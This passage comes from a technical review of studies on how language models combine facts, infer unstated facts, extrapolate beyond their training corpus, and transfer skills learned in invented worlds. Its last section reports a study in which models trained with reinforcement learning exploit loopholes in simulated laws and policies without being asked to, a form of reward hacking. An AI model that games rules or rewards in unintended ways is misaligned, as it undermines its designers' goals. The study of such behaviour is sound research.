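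A different task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities, for instance by age, which also requires two facts. A model can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts. After grokking, the models could compare entities correctly even when the facts about them had never been used in a comparison during training.

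The role of grokking is less certain. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues report that models that have grokked and models that haven't use identical inference paths for in-distribution two-hop questions. The long training may therefore not give models a new way to answer.

Finding the bridge entity inside a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues could decode the correct bridge entity from the relevant internal state 92.1% of the time for II questions while the model was still memorizing and could not yet answer new ones. The model generalized later, when its internal states for the same bridge entity became similar across questions.

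Zhang and colleagues add a reason why the upper layers can't use the second fact. When a model answers a one-hop question about Tomas's birthplace, the lower layers find Hollin, and the upper layers only convert that result into an output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive an internal representation of Tomas and have to find Hollin from it. If Tomas's birthplace appeared in training only as a separate fact, training never required the upper layers to do this.

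To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues further trained the upper layers of a trained model on the facts that had appeared only alone. They supplied each fact as internal states instead of words and included no composed examples. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially. The same explanation may account for why Balesni and colleagues failed when they trained the upper layers on birthplaces. Their training questions named the person in words, so the upper layers were not trained to start from a bridge entity that the model had retrieved internally. They suspected a mismatch of this kind between an entity as the result of one lookup and the same entity as the starting point of another.

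### Running the same layers more than once

If both steps could use the same layers, a model would need only one copy of each fact. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, which pass text repeatedly through the same block of layers. If f is the block and h⁽ʳ⁾ is the model's internal state after r passes, then

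h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾).

They used a block of four layers and a dataset of the same size as Wang and colleagues' main one. With a single pass through the block, the model is an ordinary four-layer model, and it never learned to answer OO questions. With two passes it learned to after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model does as much computation as the two-pass model but failed however long it trained, so the difference must come from sharing the layers rather than from having more of them.

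Zhang and colleagues got similar results by running four layers twice. Accuracy reached 97% on IO questions and 84% on OO questions. On facts from the database Wikidata5M, written in ordinary language, the scores were 79% and 66%.

Looped models can also extrapolate to longer chains than those in their training data. Kohli and colleagues generated a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations and started with two-hop questions. They added longer questions only when the model answered at least 95% of those at the current length correctly. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then learned chains of up to 19 with few more, which suggests that the difficult part was discovering the rule for moving along a chain.

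To compare models fairly, Kohli and colleagues then trained them all on chains of up to 12 hops. When given more passes at test time, a model trained with eight passes could answer questions of up to 19 hops, and one trained with six could answer questions of up to 14. Without the extra passes, the models struggled with chains longer than those they were trained on.

As the number of passes increases, a model's preference for the correct answer over the next best one rises to a peak and then shrinks, which researchers call overthinking. The peak is lower for longer chains, so models still fail on very long ones.

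### Restoring transfer by changing the training format

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept an ordinary eight-layer model and changed the training data instead. In a two-hop query of the form (e₁, r₁, r₂), the second relation is in third place. When the second fact appears alone, as (e₂, r₂), the same relation is in second place. Venuto and Venuto therefore added another version of every single fact, with a meaningless placeholder m at the front:

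(m, e₂, r₂) → e₃.

The relation is now in third place, as in a two-hop query. The entity e₂ is in second place, where Wang and colleagues found that the model holds the bridge entity during such a query. The new examples add no information to the original facts, and composed examples still use only the I facts.

In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on OO questions rose from near zero to 100%, again after a long delay. But the model failed on OO questions when only the O facts, the ones it had trouble using, appeared in the new format. It partly succeeded when all the I facts but only some of the O facts appeared in that format. Without any composed examples, it couldn't answer new two-hop questions of either type. Venuto and Venuto think the I facts act as a link, because the model practises them both in the new format and in composed examples, and can then treat the O facts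 the same way.

The evidence is weaker for larger worlds. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on OO questions rose more slowly and had not reached 100% when training stopped. Giving the new format to only some of the O facts didn't work at all in a world of this size. The method also depends on queries of exactly three symbols. In ordinary prose, the second relation has no fixed place, so it's unclear what would serve as the placeholder.

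### Architecture, data or test

Venuto and Venuto overcame the failure in an ordinary model by changing only the data, and Kohli and colleagues overcame it by changing only the architecture, so neither the data nor the architecture can be the whole cause. Both results make sense if an ordinary model needs a second, usable copy of any fact it uses in the second step, and training on the fact alone doesn't reward storing one. Sharing layers removes the need for the copy, while composed or reformatted examples make the copy useful during training.

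This would also explain why models do better with real facts. Web text often refers to well-known things indirectly, so a model has probably had practice identifying Scala's creator from an indirect reference. It gets no such practice with an invented person unless the experimenter writes it into the corpus. A failure to combine two invented facts is therefore better evidence about how a model handles obscure facts, which it has only read in isolation, than about its knowledge in general.

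The design of the test also matters. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) generated two separate communities of 500 entities, trained models on single facts about both, and included composed examples from only one. An ordinary eight-layer model, a looped model and an improved looped design called DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other community correctly.

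This seems to contradict the success of Kohli and colleagues' looped models, but the tests differ in two ways. Zhang and Chen's training data had two composed examples for each single fact in the first community, compared with 7.2 in the earlier dataset, and they note that looped models can generalize when the ratio is much higher. They also used a stricter test, holding out whole entities, as Karmim and colleagues did with people. Kohli and colleagues held out only individual facts, so an entity in a test question could still appear in composed examples through its other facts. Researchers describe both kinds of test as out-of-distribution.

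Zhang and Chen also question the common practice, used in many of the small-scale experiments including those of Wang and colleagues, of training a model to predict only the final answer. A real language model learns to predict every token. Suppose a training sentence begins "Oda's husband's" and continues with "birthplace". To answer a two-hop question, the model should work out at this point that the husband is Tomas, but training on every token pushes it to predict "birthplace", or whichever relation comes next.

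To measure the effect, they built a family of looped models called Baton, which pass the bridge entity to the second pass in the same form as an ordinary input word. When they trained these models only on answers, two of the three versions got nearly all the questions about the other community right and continued to do so. When they trained the same two versions on every token, one never got more than 1% right. The other peaked at an average of 78%, but its accuracy then declined in most runs, and its final scores ranged from 14% to 86%.

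In the version that had failed completely, Zhang and Chen stopped training the model to predict the second relation in composed sentences. Accuracy then peaked between 81% and 98% in all four runs, but later fell to 13% or less. Training on that prediction had therefore blocked the first step, though it was not the only reason the ability failed to last. In the version that had partly succeeded with training on every token, the later decline came from the second step, and the model could still recall both facts while losing the ability to combine them.

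## Extrapolation: answers the corpus implies or never reaches

The island documents state both facts needed to find where Oda Brill's husband was born. They list ten ferry fares but not the rule that sets them, so a model that gives the rule has worked it out from the fares. If the documents taught only addition, they would not even imply the answer to a question about compound interest. Researchers call a correct answer extrapolation whether or not the documents imply it, but they test the two cases with different designs and get quite different results.

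### Working out a fact that no document states

Early work on out-of-context reasoning stated a fact in the training data and tested whether models acted on it. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, as described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) instead trained models on only indirect evidence of a fact.

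*Connecting the Dots* gave five real cities labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, giving its distance or direction from known cities. The known cities were all more than 2,000 km away, and the distances included noise so that the model couldn't match them with memorized figures. No document identified City 50337 as Paris. When asked for the name without written reasoning, the model gave the correct city 56% of the time on average. It also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighboring countries.

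Four other tasks hid different kinds of fact:

| Hidden fact | What the training documents contained | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A function, such as x + 14 | One input and its output | Defined most of the simple functions |
| Which two of five functions were in use | Three inputs and outputs, with no function name | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Results of single flips | Low accuracy, but some sensitivity to the difference |
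| Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables was odd or even | 80% probability on the correct value |

The coin task shows most clearly that the models combined information from many documents. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more probability to "0.8" than those trained on the 70% coin. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had learned about.

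Putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on every task. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models inferred the hidden facts during training rather than recalling and combining the evidence when asked. The comparison favors fine-tuning because it used thousands of examples, although going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

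GPT-3.5 struggled to define functions that combine multiplication with addition, as the ferry's rule, 3 × distance + 2, does. On the city task, its average error was 283 km for distant cities like those in training, but it did worse on cities closer than 2,000 km. It could name Paris, so it had presumably read a good deal about how far Paris is from nearby cities, but it did not use that knowledge here. Treutlein and colleagues think it had trouble producing distances outside the range it was trained on.

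All the hidden facts were things the model already knew under another name. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) explains that a model has to use an existing representation of a city or a Python function to succeed on such tests. It reports that success varied between versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, perhaps because those representations suddenly break and recover. Locating an invented town from distances may therefore be much harder, since the model has no earlier knowledge of the town. Existing knowledge may also explain why the models could run a function backwards despite the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas a link between two invented names is arbitrary.

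Recalling earlier knowledge can also look like inference. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 5.8% of the 379 terms that it had previously gotten wrong and that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Almost none of this improvement came from the 338 terms for which the model had never produced the right identifier before fine-tuning, even when sampled with a lot of randomness. The model had mostly become better at recalling identifiers it already partly knew.

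### How the same mechanism produces true and false inferences

A model that fills in unstated facts may also fill in false ones. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both behaviors come from a tendency to associate things that occur together in training. The researchers gave each fictitious person one of five facts, such as living in Paris, and paired each fact with an implication, such as speaking French. The training text stated every person's fact but gave the implication for only 20% of them. They then tested five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on the missing implications.

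Ten possible answers were ranked by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. Random ordering would put the expected answer at 4.5 on average. If the model ranked the five answers of the right kind above the rest but ordered those five at random, the average would be 2.

| Pairing | Average rank of the expected answer, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 to 0.13 |
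| City and a wrong language | 0.19 to 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 to 3.63 |
| Profession and color | 0.82 to 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 to 1.28 |

The models did best when the pairing matched what they had already learned, but they also learned most of the arbitrary pairings to some extent. Of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings, 17 were better than 2, though a few were only slightly better. Four people per pairing could be enough for a model to extend the pairing to other people.

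Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with a single attention layer. The model scores each possible answer by adding two weights from a learned table, W, one linking the person to the answer and one linking the relation to the answer. Ma and colleagues' one-layer model for reversed facts works the same way. Real models store this table as the product of two smaller sets of weights, W = W_O W_Vᵀ, called the output and value matrices. Theorists often replace them with a single matrix, because both versions can represent the same tables. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, with the implication stated for one person in each group. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices got the missing implications right.

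The difference comes from which of the many suitable tables training tends to find. Suppose Ines Marl and Tomas Reck both come from Hollin, and the documents mention that Ines keeps goats. In a simplified table, training fixes three of the weights at 1 and leaves the weight x between Tomas and goats open:

| | Hollin | Goats |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 1 |
| Tomas | 1 | x |

Training a single matrix favors the table with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that sum is 3 + x², which is lowest when x is 0, so the model learns no link between Tomas and goats. Training two matrices favors a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower when the rows follow the same pattern. For this table the nuclear norm is

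√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

It equals about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1. The model therefore gives Tomas the same link to goats as Ines.

In the full one-layer problem, Huang and colleagues proved that the correct missing implication beats every other answer by at least the smaller of 1 and √(m_train/m_test). In each group, m_train people have a stated implication and m_test people do not. If one person has a stated implication and three do not, the lead is at least 0.58, on a scale where trained answers lead by at least 1. The lead is above zero even if only one person in a large group has a stated implication. With a single matrix, the right implication has no lead over the wrong ones. The proof covers a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention, so it offers only a possible explanation for the larger models' behaviour.

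This mechanism works the same way whether or not living in Hollin causes people to keep goats. The word "hallucination" is also debatable for an invented world. If every documented person from Hollin keeps goats, it is reasonable to guess that Tomas does too. The guess is right if the experimenter's program contains that rule and unreliable if the pattern is a coincidence, but the training text may be identical in both cases. An experimenter who doesn't want the model to extend a pattern to new people should include people who break it.

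How well a new relation generalizes also depends on what the model already knows. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested this in 11 models by creating new relations from ones the models already knew. The better a linear probe could read the answers to the original relation from the model before fine-tuning, the better the new relation generalized, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The probe's accuracy predicted generalization better than the model's recall of the original relation did.

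Sometimes a model extends a pattern much further than the training examples require. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it act as though it were from the 19th century in other contexts too. The examples would equally fit a modern speaker who likes old bird names. One plausible explanation is that most text with such names dates from that period, so the model associated the names with other features of the period. Related experiments test what a model infers about how an AI should behave.

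### Going beyond the boundary of the corpus

The bird-name model acted as if it lived in the past, but it had already been trained on modern text. Testing whether a model can go beyond its training data requires a corpus with a known boundary. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) sets that boundary at the end of Grade 5, the last year of elementary school in much of the United States, by filtering a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens.

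Their first filter discarded documents in which more than 5% of the words were usually learned after age 12. A language model then graded a sample of the remaining documents, and the researchers used those grades to train classifiers that needed less compute to sort the rest. Further rules removed documents with advanced mathematical notation or terms typical of higher grades. On a test set of school texts, the complete filter rejected everything above Grade 5 but also about 65% of the elementary material, a loss Li and colleagues accepted to get a sharper boundary. The filter kept 2.48% of 6,000 more advanced passages, but only three of those it kept contained concepts clearly too advanced.

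The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion weights on this corpus. For each size, they trained a control model in the same way on unfiltered text. The largest filtered model described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces", while its control correctly described the thought experiment. The controls strengthen the comparison because a small model might fail a difficult question whatever text it was trained on.

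Li and colleagues then tried three ways of improving the filtered models' mathematics. Larger models did much better on elementary problems and somewhat better on problems from Grades 6 and 7, which still resemble elementary arithmetic, but all three sizes stayed near zero on Grade 8 problems. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the 5-billion-weight model solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as its control.

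Post-training began with supervised examples, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This improved the filtered model's elementary mathematics but helped only modestly on harder problems, where the control gained much more. The results were the same whether the reinforcement learning used elementary problems or problems from all grades. Adding three worked examples to the prompt helped slightly on problems within the boundary but not beyond it, and written explanations had no effect.

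Li and colleagues summarize their findings on their project page as "elicitation, not acquisition". This fairly describes the methods they tried, but the experiments don't show that the model couldn't learn Grade 8 mathematics if taught. The supervised examples for the filtered model covered only elementary material. Reinforcement learning then provided harder problems and rewards but no worked solutions, and a model that rarely solves a problem has few successes to learn from. The filter removed vocabulary and notation as well as concepts, so some failures may reflect trouble understanding the question. Li and colleagues note that learning from examples in the prompt may be weaker in a 5-billion-weight model than in the largest models.

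A corpus can also be limited by date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The corpus excludes modern computing but includes scientific journals, patents and other advanced material. The researchers gave a series of such models a few example Python functions, asked them to write new ones, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked.

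The historical models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text, but their scores rose slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

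That conclusion can be drawn only cautiously, because the model was allowed 100 attempts. A model that makes the right change only 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The result still differs from LittleLearner's, where examples gave no benefit beyond the boundary. The training text of the pre-1931 model probably covers ciphers and algebra, so that model mainly needs to learn a new notation. The elementary school model may lack the concepts as well as the notation. In both studies, the successes beyond the boundary were close to something in the model's training text or prompt.

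Filtering by date is also imperfect. Levine and colleagues' model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal, although they describe historical models as free of contamination by construction. They attribute this knowledge to later text in the corpus. Conversation training can also introduce modern knowledge, so Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, restricted the responses in that stage to vocabulary from historical documents. They also wrote a test of 2,344 events that checks whether a model has knowledge from after its cutoff.

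### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can make nearly perfect predictions about a world without learning the law that governs it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. On new systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

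To test whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one set, the predicted force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

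Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly fine-tune a model on small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, then examine its answers to new cases. A model that has learned the world should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for histories that lead to different states.

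They applied this probe to models trained on the moves of the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. The models' preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. The probe's scores run from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. A transformer trained on the games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one at 0.71. For separating different boards, it scored 0.62, below the untrained transformer's 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, and this grouping is often enough to predict a legal move.

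The failure with gravity may depend on how the researchers presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The model had to learn from scratch which tokens represented neighboring places, and it learned this only roughly, so it couldn't calculate distances or a law that depends on them.

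Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise so that the models learned to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions the models could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probe recovered the force more accurately than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The researchers describe the 100-position model as following Kepler, who fitted ellipses to orbits, and the two-position model as following Newton, who explained orbits with forces.

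The two-position result is less surprising than it first appears. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. A model with only two positions can hardly make an accurate prediction without calculating something equivalent to the force. Choosing two positions also relied on knowing that Newton's law needs no more than that. And Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside their models but did not repeat the test of fine-tuning them on new tasks, so it isn't clear that the "Newtonian" model would pass it. The model that used 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so choosing the best predictor would have favored the ellipses.

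### Why the training data cannot decide between rules

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law fit the same orbits, and a design choice influenced which one the model learned. The ferry fares leave even more room for disagreement. Besides a straight line and a line that goes flat after ten miles, they fit every formula of the form

fare = 3d + 2 + c(d − 1)(d − 2)…(d − 10),

where d is the distance and c can be any number. The last term is zero at every whole-mile distance from 1 to 10, so the formula always gives the ten fares in the documents.

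If c is 10⁻¹², the fare for 6.5 miles differs from 21.5 coins by about a billionth of a coin. No practical test within the training range could detect the difference. At 40 miles, the extra term adds about 2,307 coins, raising the fare from 122 to 2,429. Most people would reject this formula as needlessly complicated, but their preference for a simpler one doesn't come from the fares. A model also has such preferences, called inductive biases, which come from its design, its training procedure and whatever it learned earlier.

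Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make this argument about language models in general. A standard measure of how well a model q matches the true distribution p of texts is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. Texts that never occur have p(x) = 0 and add nothing to it. If no document ever mentions a 40-mile trip, a model can match the documents perfectly whatever it would answer about one. Someone can still ask the question, and the model will still produce an answer.

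They demonstrated this with a small artificial language that has two rules. Each sequence must have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a may follow a b. They gave a trained model beginnings such as "abaa", which break the second rule, and checked whether it would still follow the first. It did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. They then gave two more models extra training on such beginnings, one with helpful examples and one with harmful ones. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test sequences, but their success rates on the rule-breaking ones differed widely.

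Real corpora are broad enough that few prompts are impossible, but rare cases carry so little weight that the problem remains. Suppose one document in a million gives the fare for a 40-mile trip, and a model assigns the correct fare a probability of only 10%. Its average penalty per document is higher than that of a model certain of the fare by ln(10)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000023. Reizinger and colleagues proved a similar result for learning from examples in a prompt. In the setting they studied, a model that can learn this way has others arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence that can't.

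Researchers have to vary the things that might create a preference, such as the random starting weights, the architecture or the earlier training, because a larger test set drawn from the same range would not solve the problem. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) takes this approach by comparing architectures on several artificial languages. An experimenter can also add evidence to the world. If the island's documents included a second ferry line whose fares kept rising in a straight line up to 60 miles, they would give some reason to expect the same of the original ferry, and an answer of 32 coins for 40 miles would be easier to count as a mistake.

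## Do skills measured in invented worlds carry over to real ones?

Researchers have fairly good evidence, at least in small models, that practice in an invented world makes a model better at real questions. They have much less evidence that a failure measured in an invented world predicts a failure on real questions.

### The same world with real and invented names

The most direct comparison is to ask a model the same questions about both kinds of world. *SynthWorlds* does this with 6,290 documents based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a renamed copy of each. The renaming is consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The researchers also moved every date by 39 years, which preserves the intervals between events. A language model wrote the invented version first, because a model writing about Austria might add facts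 about Vienna from memory. The researchers then restored the real names. Finally, they told a model that the invented documents described real things in disguise and discarded every document whose subject it could identify.

They measure the value of stored knowledge as

KA = P_R − P_S,

where P_R is a model's score with real names, P_S is its score with invented names, and KA stands for "knowledge advantage".

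One of the two tasks has 1,200 questions that each combine facts from two to four documents, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The score, out of 100, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| What the model received | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | Gap | Gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
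| Documents from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Documents from repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Ten documents, including all the right ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 |

The score of 0.2 confirms that renaming made the models' memories useless. A single search raised both scores but widened the gap between them. Repeated searching closed about a quarter of the original gap for GPT-5-mini and over half of it for Gemini.

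When the models had the right documents, they combined facts about invented things at least as well as facts about real ones. Two open-weight OpenAI models did 9 to 10 points better with invented names, probably because memorized facts about the real things interfered with reading the documents. A test that puts all the facts in the prompt may therefore predict performance on real documents fairly well, or slightly overstate it.

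Much of the gap came from finding the documents. With GPT-5-mini, the top five results of a single search included 56% of the necessary documents when names were real and 45% when they were invented. The search tool uses a language model to index the documents, so the gap includes the tool's difficulty with unfamiliar names as well as the answering model's.

The other task is to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached 50.8% of targets with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Showing it the text of each page raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%. The text was equivalent in both versions, but real names still allowed shortcuts. For example, a model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess that Ghent's page leads towards Brussels. With page text, GPT-5-mini failed 69% of the time with invented names and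 48% with real ones, so testing only the invented version would overstate how often it fails with real names.

### Training on fictional families and testing on Wikipedia

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in invented worlds helps with real questions. They trained four models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on 10,000 questions about PhantomWiki's computer-generated communities. Each prompt contained all 25 articles about a community, and the models could write out their reasoning.

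The training method was reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of up to 16 answers to each question, and answer i receives the weight

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R_i is the answer's score. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. Only the final answer affects the score, so the model receives no examples of good reasoning during this training beyond a few in the prompt.

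The researchers then tested the models on five sets of multi-hop questions drawn from Wikipedia or Wikidata, with the relevant passages mixed among irrelevant ones. The smallest model's scores rose by between 56% and 131%, though from a low starting point. Training on three other kinds of generated problem also helped: arithmetic word problems, family relationships, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

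Some of this improvement could come from learning to put the answer where the marking program looks for it. To measure that effect, the researchers trained copies of the models with a reward for using the right answer format, whether or not the answer was correct. One older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions about Wikipedia, so much of its apparent progress was formatting. The newer Qwen3 models already used the format. The table compares this control with two ways of training them on the arithmetic problems:

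| Training | 0.6B model: new arithmetic problems | 0.6B model: HotpotQA | 1.7B model: new arithmetic problems | 1.7B model: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.36 | 14% | 0.59 |
| Reward for format only | – | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 77% | 0.40 | 77% | 0.58 |
| Reward for correct answers | 65% | 0.48 | 85% | 0.67 |

Kabra and colleagues attribute all of the Qwen3 models' improvement to learning to combine facts. The results support this well for the smaller model but less well for the larger one, where the format reward alone produced about 0.05 of the 0.07 gain. The remaining gain of about 0.02 is close to the standard errors, so it is hard to say how much of it is real.

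Scores in an invented world can also mislead researchers choosing a training method. For the smaller model, imitating worked solutions led to better results than reinforcement learning on the generated arithmetic, but worse results on the real questions in HotpotQA.

The models also improved on new fictional communities and on questions with more steps than those in training, so better recall of Wikipedia can't explain all of the improvement. Their written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers too. The arithmetic problems contain no chains of relatives, so the models may have learned something broader, such as keeping track of one result while working out the next.

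The models with 4 and 7 billion parameters improved less consistently. The researchers had to generate fewer answers per question for these models because of limited memory, so the training setup may be the cause, rather than the models' size. Training on real questions still worked better than training on fictional ones.

### Search agents trained in fictional worlds

In the later PhantomEnvironments experiments, Kabra and colleagues removed the articles from the prompt. The model receives only a question and has to write its own search queries, each of which returns three articles. The researchers trained four models on about 55,000 questions of up to seven steps, then tested them on six search benchmarks. These are some of the scores before and after training, with the gap between the two versions of SynthWorlds:

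| Model | HotpotQA | FRAMES (2 to 15 steps) | SynthWorlds, real names | SynthWorlds, invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 12.6 → 27.4 | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 | 7.8 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 16.2 → 35.4 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 8.0 → −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 6.8 → 23.4 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 14.1 → 21.6 | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 7.0 → 8.4 |

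Every model improved on all six benchmarks, five of which concern real things. Llama started with very low scores, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to use the search commands at all.

The researchers also trained copies of the models on the same number of real questions, using Wikipedia as it stood in 2018. These copies did better than the ones trained on fictional questions on three benchmarks built from similar material. The smaller Qwen model averaged 56.7 after training on real questions and 52.2 after training on fictional ones. On the newer benchmarks, the Qwen models did better after fictional training, while the other two models still did better after real training, but by a smaller margin.

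One explanation is that training on real questions reinforces answering from memory, while fictional questions require the model to search. The smaller Qwen model's results fit this explanation, since the gap between its scores on real and invented names grew from 8 points to 11 after real training and almost disappeared after fictional training. But for Llama and Phi, fictional training changed the gap little relative to the standard errors of one to two points on each score, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

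The models also learned different search habits. The Qwen models ran more searches as questions required more steps, and they did the same in a new community ten times the size of the one used in training. Llama's number of searches rose and then levelled off, and Phi's was unrelated to difficulty.

Adding practice questions such as "who is older?" helped the models, especially Llama, answer real comparison questions. Adding conditions on personal attributes made the models worse at real searches, because rare attributes allowed a shortcut.

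### Loopholes in realistic and fantasy rules

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way its designer did not intend. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models do this with laws and company policies. In each of 72 simulated settings, a model reads the rules and scoring scheme and writes a strategy. Its instructions never tell it to look for loopholes. A second model works out the strategy's consequences and scores it, and reinforcement learning favours strategies that score well. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the simulation adds a rule to close it.

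Thirty-two of the settings use real rules as they stood before institutions closed known loopholes. One such loophole is hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper connecting flight and gets off at the stopover. The trained model's strategies matched 61% of the corrections the researchers had removed from the rules. However, a model that has read about hidden-city ticketing may simply remember it.

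To distinguish finding a loophole from remembering one, the researchers had a language model write 20 realistic settings with planted loopholes, which people then checked and refined. The researchers then had each setting rewritten as fantasy, with institutions such as magical academies and interstellar alliances, and with instructions to keep the rewards, constraints, possible actions and consequences identical. The percentages below are the share of known corrections that the strategies matched.

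| Method | Realistic version | Fantasy version |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| One large batch of attempts | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters strategies | 52.4% | 59.5% |

The equal scores for reinforcement learning suggest that the model exploits the structure of the rules and doesn't need to recognize the institution. But the other methods, which leave the model's weights unchanged, all scored 4 to 16 points higher in the fantasy versions, which is hard to explain if the rewriting changed only the surface. The rewriting may have made the planted loopholes easier to notice or the corrections easier to match. Liu and colleagues found that their automatic matching agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 pairs, but all the pairs came from the real rules.

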